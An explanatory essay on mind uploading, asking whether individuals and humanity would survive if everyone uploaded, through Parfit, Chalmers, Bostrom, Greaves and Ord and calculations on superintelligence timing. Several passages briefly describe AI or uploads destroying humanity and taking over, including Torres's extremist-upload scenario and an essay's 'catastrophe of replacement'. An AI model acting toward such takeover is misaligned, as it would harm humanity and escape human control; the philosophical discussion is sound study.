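# The survival of individuals and the survival of humanity in a future of uploaded minds

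## What uploading is, and the two questions it raises about survival

Mind uploading, which nobody has yet done, would copy a person's mind from a brain into a computer, where it would go on thinking and feeling. Philosophers discuss it partly because it raises two questions about survival that people seldom have reason to separate. If everyone now alive uploaded and no biological humans remained, one could ask whether each person had survived and, separately, whether humanity had.

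### How uploading would work

Uploading is technically called whole brain emulation. An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to produce the same mental life and behaviour. An upload is the emulated mind that results from scanning a particular person's brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the field's founding roadmap in 2008 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their basic method is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original.

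Under the roadmap's hypothesis, a brain could be emulated from a complete record of its low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without anyone understanding how the brain produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console that runs games the programmer has never studied. Some understanding of the brain is still necessary, if only to know which details to record.

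The word "emulation" is used in contrast to mere simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would reproduce the behaviour and its causes, so it would find the memory or report that there was none.

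Neuroscientists are nowhere near this for a human being. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped down to the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues report full proofreading for only 104 neurons. Complete wiring diagrams do exist for fruit fly brains. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that the company connected to a simulated body. The virtual fly moved towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate.

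Social media posts announced that a fly had been "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body came with its own routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model did little more than switch them on. It also argues that an upload has to carry an individual's memories or synaptic strengths, and that a model without them is only a generic fly. Eon Systems itself lists learning and changes of internal state among the things largely missing. The second objection is the one that bears on survival, because an upload has to be of a particular person, and a program that thinks like people in general would not be an upload of anyone.

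There are several ways to get the information out of a head, and they leave the original person in very different conditions.

In *destructive scanning*, technicians freeze the brain or fix it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the nerve cells from one slice to the next. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reports that many people expect some form of this to be feasible first. All current mapping at the level of synapses works this way, on dead tissue. A wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly each cell responds to its neighbours, so researchers would probably also need recordings from the brain while it was alive, or a reliable way to infer function from structure.

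*Non-destructive scanning* would leave the original alive and well, with an upload running alongside. Movement and diffusion in living tissue make this difficult. In cats, the pulse in the arteries alone shifts brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, and the diffusion of water limits magnetic resonance imaging to a resolution of about 7.7 micrometres, far too coarse for synapses. Freezing the brain would remove both problems but would not leave the original alive. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap rates the prospects as poor without very invasive probes or swarms of microscopic machines inside the living brain.

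*Gradual replacement* replaces the brain's neurons one by one, without ever scanning the whole brain at once. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, and takes its place. The device then moves on to another neuron, until none of the originals is left. The person could be awake throughout and might notice nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this method would come first, because engineers would have to splice working parts into a living, changing organ, and anyone able to do that could certainly scan a brain by disassembly.

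A more speculative proposal requires neither a living nor a preserved brain. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct a dead person from video, writings, medical scans and the testimony of friends. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives a numerical reason to doubt the part that relies on recorded experience. A lifetime's recording comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ connection strengths, distributed among about 10²² possible connections. But Chalmers includes detailed brain images among the records, so the two positions may be closer than they look.

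### Does this person still exist?

Chalmers writes that, from a self-interested point of view, the key question about uploading is "will I survive?" He splits it into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be me. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can have experiences, while others think that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. The second question hardly arises unless the upload is conscious, so suppose that it is. If a woman called Ruth goes through destructive scanning, and an upload wakes with her memories, sense of humour and opinions, the question is whether Ruth still exists.

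The upload's being exactly like Ruth does not show that she survives, because "the same" has two meanings. In Parfit's example, two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. Philosophers call them qualitatively identical (they share all their qualities) but not numerically identical (they are not one and the same thing). If somebody paints one of the balls red, it is no longer like its earlier self, yet it is the same ball. Similarly, Ruth at sixty has little in common with Ruth at six, but she is the same person. Chalmers gives the opposite case, a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Killing the twin would leave Chalmers alive, and if Chalmers were killed, he would be dead even if the twin lived on.

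Personal survival is a matter of numerical identity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains in terms of counting. If we point to someone now and then describe someone at another time, have we referred to two things, or to one thing twice? The entry warns against asking whether someone is still "the same person". When relatives say that a man is not the same person after a stroke, they mean that he has changed, which he can do only if he still exists. Asking whether he still exists avoids the confusion.

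Even a perfect likeness between an upload and the original person does not settle whether that person has survived. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit (1995) imagines a teletransporter. A machine on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a perfect copy out of new matter. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel. Others think that the traveller dies and a replica wakes up in his place. The two camps can agree on every detail of what the person on Mars is like, including that he seems to remember pressing the button. His report that the trip went well does not resolve the disagreement, because both camps expect him to make it. For the same reason, an upload who tells her family that she is Ruth and that she feels fine has not shown that Ruth survived.

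Non-destructive scanning also shows the difference. Chalmers imagines that someone scanned a man called Dave yesterday without harming him, so that today there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Many things can be exactly alike, but each is identical only to itself. If BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave, then BioDave is DigiDave, which is hard to believe when one has a biological body and the other runs on a computer. Theories of personal identity differ on which of the two is Dave, if either is, and on whether Dave's prospects would have been different had the scan destroyed his brain.

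### Does humanity still exist?

The second question is about the survival of humanity rather than of individuals like Ruth or Dave, and it is harder to say what "humanity" means. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds that writers on human extinction use the word in many ways without agreeing on one. At least four of its possible meanings matter for a world of uploads.

The most familiar meaning of "humanity" is the species *Homo sapiens*. A species goes extinct when its last member dies. Uploads have no cells or genes, so in this sense humanity would be extinct in a world that contained only uploads, even if the uploads were doing well.

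A line of descent can continue after a species disappears. *Homo sapiens* might disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard humanity as extinct in that event. Uploads would also derive from humans, but through scanning rather than birth. Someone who thinks that descent requires birth will deny that uploads continue the line. On a looser reading, any successor continues the line if its existence traces back to human beings in the right way.

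"Humanity" may also mean a culture with its history. Johann Frick, a philosopher whose example Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines successive human generations that each start from nothing, without knowing that any earlier generation lived. The species and the line of descent continue, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" has gone. A world of uploads could be the opposite case, with no human bodies but all of our recorded culture preserved.

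The last sense of "humanity" is Earth-originating intelligent life, which is how Bostrom defined it in 2013. This sense is broader than the others because it includes both uploads and artificial minds that were not copied from a human brain. It also excludes some possible members of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns describes a virus that spreads across the Earth and removes everyone's ability to reason. The species would still exist and reproduce, but it would be odd to say that intelligent life of the human kind had survived.

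### How the two answers combine

Each question can receive a yes or a no, which gives four possible verdicts on a world where everybody has uploaded.

| Do the people who uploaded still exist? | Does humanity still exist? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The people who went into the scanner live on as uploads, and humanity lives on with them. |
| Yes | No | The people live on as uploads, but they have outlived humanity. |
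| No | Yes | The people died in the scanner, and the uploads carry humanity on without them. |
| No | No | The people died, and the uploads continue neither them nor humanity. |

The meaning of "humanity" limits which rows can describe a world containing only uploads. If the word means the human species, that world falls in the second or fourth row, whether or not the individuals survived. If it means Earth-originating intelligent life, and the uploads really do have minds, the world falls in the first or third row.

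Neither answer entails the other. Humanity can outlast all of its current members, since everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead and humanity is still here in all four senses. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives each of its trees as long as new ones grow. She reads the philosopher Toby Ord as treating humanity as something that would remain the same even if different people replaced all its members. Ordinary replacement is slow, though, and the generations overlap, whereas a destructive upload of the whole population might take a week.

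It is harder to find cases in which individuals survive but humanity does not. Suppose that everyone now alive stops ageing and nobody ever has another child. A hundred thousand years later, all these people are still alive, but the line of descent has stopped. The species survives, because *Homo sapiens* lasts as long as any member does. For a person to outlast the species, they would have to live on as an upload after the last biological human had died, and whether that is possible depends on the answer to the first question. The reasoning-destroying virus separates personal survival from the survival of culture and intelligent life, at least if animalists are right that each of us is a biological organism. Every organism survives the illness, but none can reason or read.

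People rarely notice that the survival of individuals and the survival of humanity are separate questions, partly because of how they talk about disaster. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. This definition does not refer to particular people. In the usual examples the omission makes no practical difference, because an asteroid that ends humanity does so by killing everyone alive. Uploading is unusual because it might end every human life without ending humanity, or end the species without killing anyone.

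The word "we" can refer to humanity as a whole or to each member of a group. Someone born in 1990 can truthfully say that we reached the Moon in 1969, because "we" there means humanity. "We all survived the crash" is true only if each passenger did. Finneron-Burns notices that Ord means humanity when he says that extinction would destroy "our future" and "our potential". His "our" includes her, although she is forty, can expect about forty-three more years, and does not plan on any great discoveries. The question of whether we would survive uploading is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean whether a particular person would wake up in the machine, or whether civilisation would carry on. The first question depends on whether the scanner would kill her, but civilisation could carry on even if it did.

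## The view that intelligent life must go on, whoever carries it

On one view of the future, it matters most that civilisation continues, and far less whether Ruth is part of it. Someone who holds this view can grieve for Ruth and think that the people who scanned her did wrong, but will deny that humanity lost its future with her, because other minds are there to live it. The view is impersonal, meaning that the value of an outcome does not depend on which people exist in it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves state it most clearly in their definitions of existential catastrophe, which they wrote to help decide which disasters humanity should try hardest to prevent.

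### Why the definitions leave out the human species

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea of an existential risk, defined as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) made two changes to this definition. The extinction now has to be premature, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity died out in the far future after achieving most of what it could. The potential is now a potential for "desirable future development". Both definitions have one clause about extinction and one about potential, and neither mentions human beings.

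In the 2013 paper, Bostrom deliberately requires only that intelligent life continue, whatever its species. By intelligence he means the capacity to develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. He leaves out species because a biological category need not match anything we have reason to value. One test of whether two populations belong to the same species is whether they can interbreed. If our descendants altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people like us, they would by that test have left *Homo sapiens*, but nobody could tell from that fact alone whether something terrible had happened. We would need to know what they had become. Bostrom thinks that the change might be very desirable, and that a permanent bar on all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

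Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar position by proposing definitions and revising them. Her Candidate Definition 1.1 defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. It has two faults. Humans will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. And the extinction of the species need not be a loss if suitable successors take its place.

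Greaves works out which successors are suitable by asking why the extinction of humans would be so much worse than the extinction of most other animals. She gives two reasons. The first is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species. The second is intelligence, which has let humans develop technologies that hugely increase their numbers and living standards, and might one day let them settle other planets. A successor with both properties would have everything that made humans special, whether it evolved from us, was made in a laboratory or arose by mutation in a competing species.

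She also drops the requirement that the successors live on Earth, because physical location has no moral importance in itself. But an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our extinction, because she measures a catastrophe by how much value it destroys, not by its share of all the value in the universe. Candidate Definition 1.2 therefore defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

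Greaves adds in a note that these two conditions are proxies for a more fundamental requirement, that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. On this reasoning, a non-sentient AI could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create many such beings.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of that name, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. When the interviewer asks whether the beings of the far future would still be humanity, Ord replies that he uses the word broadly, and sometimes writes of humanity "or our rightful heirs". He would include digital beings if they could follow one of the best courses open to us, but not successors with very little value. He finds Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" slightly too broad,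 because it would also cover an unrelated animal that evolved intelligence after humanity died out. Uploads don't raise this problem, since they derive from us.

Ord also has reasons to care more about the role humanity plays than about who plays it. Humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. All other species on Earth will be gone in about a billion years, when the planet becomes uninhabitable, unless humans or something humans have made can save them. A chimpanzee would gain as much from being rescued by uploads as by people with bodies.

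He also argues from the debt each generation owes to earlier ones. Without the tools and ideas our ancestors handed down, we could not make even a crude iron shovel, and a generation that failed to hand them on would be the first of 10,000 to do so. Uploads with our memories and libraries would be well placed to receive this inheritance. They could also continue the cooperation that, as Finneron-Burns reads Ord, is part of what makes humans into humanity.

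This case is strong, and it does not depend on utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks that uploads could not be humanity's heirs has to name something of value that they would lack, and the ability to interbreed with us does not seem like a good candidate.

### Changing only who the uploads are

A test shows how far each definition leaves out the fate of individuals. In it, everyone now alive has gone through destructive scanning, no biological humans remain, and eight billion uploads have built a thriving civilisation. Two versions of this world differ only in whether the uploads are the people who were scanned. Every other detail is the same, including the hardware, the memories, the friendships and the minds that the uploads later create. In one version Ruth has survived, and in the other she died and a new person has her memories. Philosophers who think the other facts already settle whether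 Ruth survived will say that only one version is possible, but they can treat the test as a comparison of two opinions about a single world.

Here are the results for definitions and clauses that concern only extinction, assuming that the uploads are conscious.

| Definition or clause | If the uploads are the same people | If the uploads are new people |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves, 1.1: extinction of the human species | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
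| Bostrom, 2002: annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Bostrom, 2013: premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Greaves, 1.2: premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The two columns match because each verdict depends on whether something of a certain kind still exists, and both versions contain the same number of things of each kind. Under Definition 1.1, which Greaves rejects, a catastrophe occurs even if everyone survived the scanning and was glad of it.

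Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a simple definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of "our descendants". The definition is meant to cover extinction, so a future of uploads would not count as an existential catastrophe whether the uploads are us or our successors, at least if a line of descent can continue through scanning. Taken literally, the wording leaves out uploads who are us, because nobody descends from themselves.

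If the uploads have no experiences, there would be a catastrophe under Greaves's Definition 1.2, since no sentient life would remain. It would not be one under Bostrom's extinction clause, because a civilisation of unconscious programs might still have language, science, technology and a growing culture. However, one of Bostrom's examples of a badly flawed future is a world in which unconscious machines have replaced biological minds, leaving great wealth and arguably nobody to enjoy it.

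The clauses about potential and value leave more room for personal survival. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but irreparably achieves only a small part of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, a good beginning later goes permanently wrong. Bostrom points out that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, while the other two classes require a judgement about value.

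An upload civilisation that reaches maturity has avoided stagnation, whoever its members are. Whether it is a flawed realisation depends on what makes a future valuable. Bostrom allows that a future might contain vast numbers of very happy minds and still lack "some other crucial ingredient". He does not suggest that the ingredient is the survival of people like Ruth. If it were, and were important enough, the world of uploads would be a flawed realisation only in the version where she died.

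Greaves's Candidate Definition 3.1 is open in the same way. It defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Ord's definition is open too, since he told the Future of Life Institute that our potential is the value of the best worlds we could realistically bring about, and somebody might think that the best worlds include us. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, and most people want not to die. Two people could therefore accept one of these definitions, agree that the scanner kills, and still disagree about whether uploading everyone would be an existential catastrophe.

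Someone who does give personal survival that much weight might never learn whether uploading was an existential catastrophe. Definition 3.1 depends on the value an event actually destroys, so we can never be certain at the time which events qualify. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that seems permanent but might yet fall. Later events would settle that case, but they might not settle the case of uploading, even after a million years, because the uploads would behave in the same way whether or not they were the original people.

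Partly for reasons of this kind, Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability given the evidence. The loss then depends on how likely it was that the scanner killed people. She also imagines a dictatorship that rules the world openly, while only its inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it. In her view the takeover is the catastrophe, and if everyone else later discovered that it was permanent, the discovery would only be evidence that the catastrophe had happened. By the same reasoning, if the uploads later proved that nobody survives scanning, the proof would be terrible news about something that had happened long before.

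Some critics find it absurd to say that no catastrophe has occurred when everyone has died. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that the first person to be uploaded is a religious extremist. The upload copies itself to form a whole society, which makes itself far more intelligent than we are, destroys humanity, colonises the cosmos and lives happily from then on. Intelligent life has neither ended nor lost its potential, so under Bostrom's 2002 definition no existential disaster has occurred.

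Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a single upload improves itself until nobody can resist it and then shapes the world to suit itself. He counts this as an existential disaster, because such a world might realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. He could say the same about the extremists, but only if their civilisation turned out badly. If it were as good as anything humanity could have built, he would have to accept Torres's conclusion. This is less shocking than it sounds, because "existential catastrophe" is a technical term for the loss of a future, and an event can be the worst crime ever committed without causing that loss.

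Torres suggests repairing the definition by specifying whose destruction counts, either the current population's or that of any future population we care about. If the current population is the relevant group, uploading everyone destroys it only in the version where the uploads are new people.

### Where one generation's death falls on Bostrom's grids

Bostrom also classifies risks on a six-cell grid, published in 2002, which shows more precisely what the death of everyone now alive would amount to. The grid sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global, depending on the size of the group at risk, and intensity is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Terminal outcomes include death and anything else that permanently cripples people's chances of living as they want to, such as a lifetime in prison. Existential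 risks are those that are both global and terminal.

Ageing is hard to classify in this scheme. It kills everyone, so it seems global and terminal, yet humanity goes on. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this is why Bostrom enlarged the grid. In 2008, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a version that added a "transgenerational" level of scope and had a question mark in the box for ageing.

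By 2013 the main grid had fifteen cells. Bostrom had renamed intensity "severity", which could be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing event causes death or permanently and drastically reduces the quality of life. He had also added two levels above global scope, trans-generational for events that affect numerous generations and pan-generational for events that affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk has to be both crushing and pan-generational.

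If the uploads are new people, then eight billion people have died in the scanner. That loss is crushing in severity and global in scope, because it affects the entire population, but it is not pan-generational, because later generations flourish. It belongs in the same cell as a short-lived tyranny over the whole world, two levels below an existential catastrophe. If the uploads are the original people, nobody has died, and the event is at most endurable. Whether Ruth survived therefore affects the severity of the event but cannot raise its scope.

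The scheme gives a stranger answer if death by copying continues beyond the first generation. Suppose that scanning kills, and that moving an upload between computers kills in the same way. Every later generation would then die too, perhaps many times over, each time leaving a replica that noticed nothing. Read literally, the scheme would class this as crushing and pan-generational, although the civilisation has lost none of its potential. Torres avoids this problem by separating how many people an event affects at one time from how far its effects extend through time. Ageing is then global, terminal and merely generational, because it affects the members of the lineage and not the lineage itself. Repeated deaths by copying would be classified the same way.

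### How small a share of the future the living are

On the impersonal view, people alive today are also a very small part of what is at stake. Bostrom's deliberately cautious estimate of the number of future lives leaves out space travel and software minds. He follows Parfit in assuming that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and he assumes that a billion people could live on it at a time. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century.

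About eight billion people are alive today, less than one in a million of the 10¹⁶ lives that could be lived. Parfit's claim that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent relies on the same imbalance.

Bostrom's larger estimate is more relevant here because it assumes that most future minds will run on computers. He supposes that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ emulated minds. If stars last five billion years on average, each could support 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience. He multiplies this by the number of stars within reach to get a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ years.

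If the eight billion people now alive have an average of forty years left, they have 3.2 × 10¹¹ years between them. That is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴³ of the larger total, and 3.2 × 10⁻²³ of the 10³⁴ years that Bostrom estimates for biological humans spread across the reachable universe.

Bostrom calculates from the cautious estimate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By the same method, saving all eight billion people now alive from a deadly scanner would be worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by eight in ten million. If hurried uploading reduced the risk of extinction by even one in a million, hurrying would be better by this calculation, even if everyone now alive died.

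We can also work out how much the survival of present people would have to matter before their deaths counted as an existential catastrophe. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Present people would lose the rest of their lives, and future people would never live. Let *P* be the number of present lives, *F* the number of future lives, and *w* the weight of a present life compared with a future one. If the uploads are new people, and all the later lives go ahead, the fraction of value lost is

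*wP* / (*wP* + *F*).

With equal weights, *w* is 1 and the fraction is the tiny share already calculated. Greaves says a "large fraction" might mean 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. On the cautious estimate, each present life would have to count as much as 1.25 million future lives for the fraction to reach 50 per cent, and more than 11 million for it to reach 90 per cent. On the estimate with software minds, which Bostrom converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, reaching even 50 per cent would require a weight of more than 10⁴².

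Ordinary partiality toward living people is therefore far too weak to change the result. Someone who valued a living person a thousand times as much as a future one would still conclude that the death of everyone alive was not an existential catastrophe. Only people who give future lives almost no weight, or who do not think the value of lives adds up in this way, would disagree.

The calculation cannot show that such people are wrong, because the opposite view is one of its assumptions. Bostrom acknowledges assuming that the value of lives adds up, and that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whether or not the person already exists. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, objects that this is a numbers game with only one possible result, and that a universal idea like Earth-originating intelligent life neglects the lives people are actually living. Bostrom's early paper gives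 this objection some support, since it describes the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though it grants that they were tragic for the people involved.

Højme is right that the argument depends mostly on its assumption about value. But a small share of an enormous total can still be an enormous loss, and the death of eight billion people is no less bad for them because others will live later. Bostrom offers maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and says there are clearly other moral ends. A defender of the impersonal view can appeal to one of those ends, such as not killing people, to object to the deadly scanner.

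The total of 10⁵⁴ years is the same whoever lives them, but how many of them go to present people depends on whether people survive as their uploads. Bostrom notes that minds running on computers could have unlimited life spans, and that even a person-affecting view should therefore look to the very long run. If Ruth is her upload, she might live through much of that future. Divided equally among today's eight billion people, it would give each of them more than 10⁴⁴ years. If she is not her upload, she gets none of it. The difference matters enormously to Ruth but barely changes the impersonal total.

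### What Bostrom left open about people now alive

In one passage of the 2002 paper, the fate of present people could decide the matter. The passage discusses what Bostrom calls "shrieks", outcomes in which humanity gives way to a form of posthumanity that achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He observes that we cannot tell which outcomes are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. One could argue, he says, that a large part of what we would find desirable in a posthuman world is that it contains as many as possible of the people alive now, since many of us very much want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman ourselves.

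Bostrom concludes that if what is "desirable" depends especially on the people living now, a posthuman world that arrives after almost all of them have died is a shriek, however well it goes. Without a breakthrough in extending life or widespread cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), even a smooth transition to a posthuman world that took eighty years would therefore count as a major existential risk. He adds that the "if" about what is desirable is loaded with "a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, which he does not try to resolve.

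Bostrom supposes that the survival of present people makes up a large portion of what is desirable. That portion stays the same size however many people come later, so he avoids having to say how many future lives one present life is worth. On this kind of view, who the uploads are can change the conclusion.

This view gives opposite answers about uploading in the two versions of the test. If the uploads are the same people, a prompt and universal upload brings almost everybody now alive into the posthuman world, as this view recommends, and waiting eighty years would be the catastrophe. If the uploads are new people, the posthuman world arrives without any of us, as it would after the long delay, and uploading is itself a shriek. Waiting would let people live out their current lives, but the end result would be no better unless medicine could keep them alive in the meantime.

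One good reason not to build this view into the definition of existential catastrophe is that "people who are currently alive" refers to different people at different times. Everyone alive in 1850 died without seeing a posthuman world, so by the standard of someone speaking then, an existential catastrophe has already happened. The same is true for almost every earlier generation. Somebody could accept this and conclude that ageing is a continuous catastrophe, but the term would then no longer single out events that close off the future, which is what Bostrom introduced it to do. In his 2013 grid, ageing is "crushing" in severity but lies outside the cell for existential risks.

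That placement does not answer the question about value. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that it makes no difference whether a person already exists, though he says one could relax this assumption. The open question matters in practice because he also argues that if we know what is going to happen, and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, we can count it as an existential risk even if nothing about it would in fact be bad. Universal destructive uploading could qualify, but only for someone who takes seriously both the possibility that scanning kills and the possibility that the survival of present people makes up most of the value at stake.

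Agreement would not remove the risk. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes, and warns that we might still choose a dismally flawed one that looks best at the time. Everyone on Earth might vote to upload, each mistakenly expecting to wake up in the machine.

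## The view that people now alive must survive

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, chiefly those who already exist. If scanning kills the eight billion people now alive, and the uploads are different people who only resemble them, then the uploads' happiness does nothing to make up for those deaths.

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces this view to two claims that many people find intuitive, although he rejects the view. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together they imply that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. Holders of the view also object that the rival, impersonal view treats people as mere containers of value, so that one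 person can replace another without loss. A world where new uploads have taken everybody's place would be an especially clear case of such replacement.

The view need not be selfish either. Someone could give away all her money and risk her life for strangers and still think that her duties are to people who exist.

### Why speed competes with safety

In 2003 Bostrom asked what a utilitarian should want from technology. For a utilitarian who counts happy lives, losing the future altogether would be far worse than reaching it late. Delay still seems very bad, because stars are burning out while nobody uses their energy. But Bostrom calculated that, for this kind of utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

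Bostrom then considered a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad only because it harms people who have lived or are living. He first assumed that nobody now alive has any real chance of seeing the distant future. Sudden extinction would then take about forty years of life from each of them. He put that harm in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

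Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that medicine will defeat ageing within the lifetime of people now alive. A person alive today might then live for billions of years with far greater mental powers, and even a small chance of that could outweigh the rest of her prospects. This depends on whether extra life stays valuable as it accumulates. Money has diminishing returns, since Bill Gates is not dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but Bostrom saw no clear reason why a longer life and a larger mind should have them too.

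For someone with this view, it is not enough that humankind survives to settle the stars. In Bostrom's words, "it is crucial that extant people be saved". A delay of a hundred years might leave humanity's future intact, but almost everyone now alive would be dead. The impersonal utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, whereas the person-affecting one has to balance the danger that people will die of old age against the danger that a catastrophe will kill them all. (Bostrom had touched on this a year earlier, in his remark about posthuman worlds that arrive too late for us.)

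Doubts about prediction can also lead people to focus on those now alive. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends faster AI progress for the sake of people alive today, arguing that nobody can foresee a policy's effects over billions of years. It describes AI systems destroying humanity and building their own civilisation as a "catastrophe of replacement", because Earth-originating intelligence could still spread through the universe.

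According to that essay, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile for a cut of only one point. The arithmetic supports both judgements if only people now alive are counted. Among eight billion people, one point of risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in a decade, though faster medicine would not have saved them all.

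### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the trade-off in a series of scenarios where people launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It might kill everyone or bring medicine that stops people ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because we will all die if nothing changes. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make.

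The first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, people's death rate would stay at that of healthy twenty-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years and would usually die in an accident or by violence.

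Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. At 97 per cent, the average person would exchange 40 expected years for 42.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

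*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. It falls to 33.3 per cent if life is no better and people can expect 60 years instead of 1,400.

In a later model, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by a tenth of its current size each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent. Further delay would make the launch safer, but more of the people it was meant to save would die first.

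Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standpoint for his analysis and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he adds in a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timing all things considered also depends on other important factors. His argument does not rely on uploading. He mentions it as a more radical possibility that could make lives vastly longer, especially with backup copies, but ignores it to keep the estimate of 1,400 years conservative.

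### The same bet on a destructive upload

Although Bostrom does not put uploading through his model, the sums carry over easily. Suppose that Ruth has 40 years left and can go through destructive scanning today. The scan will certainly work, the upload will certainly be conscious, and it can expect to live for 1,400 years. She doubts only whether it will be her. Let *s* be the probability that it is. Scanning raises her life expectancy if

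*s* × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if *s* is above about 2.9 per cent. If the upload could expect only 60 years, *s* would have to be above about 67 per cent.

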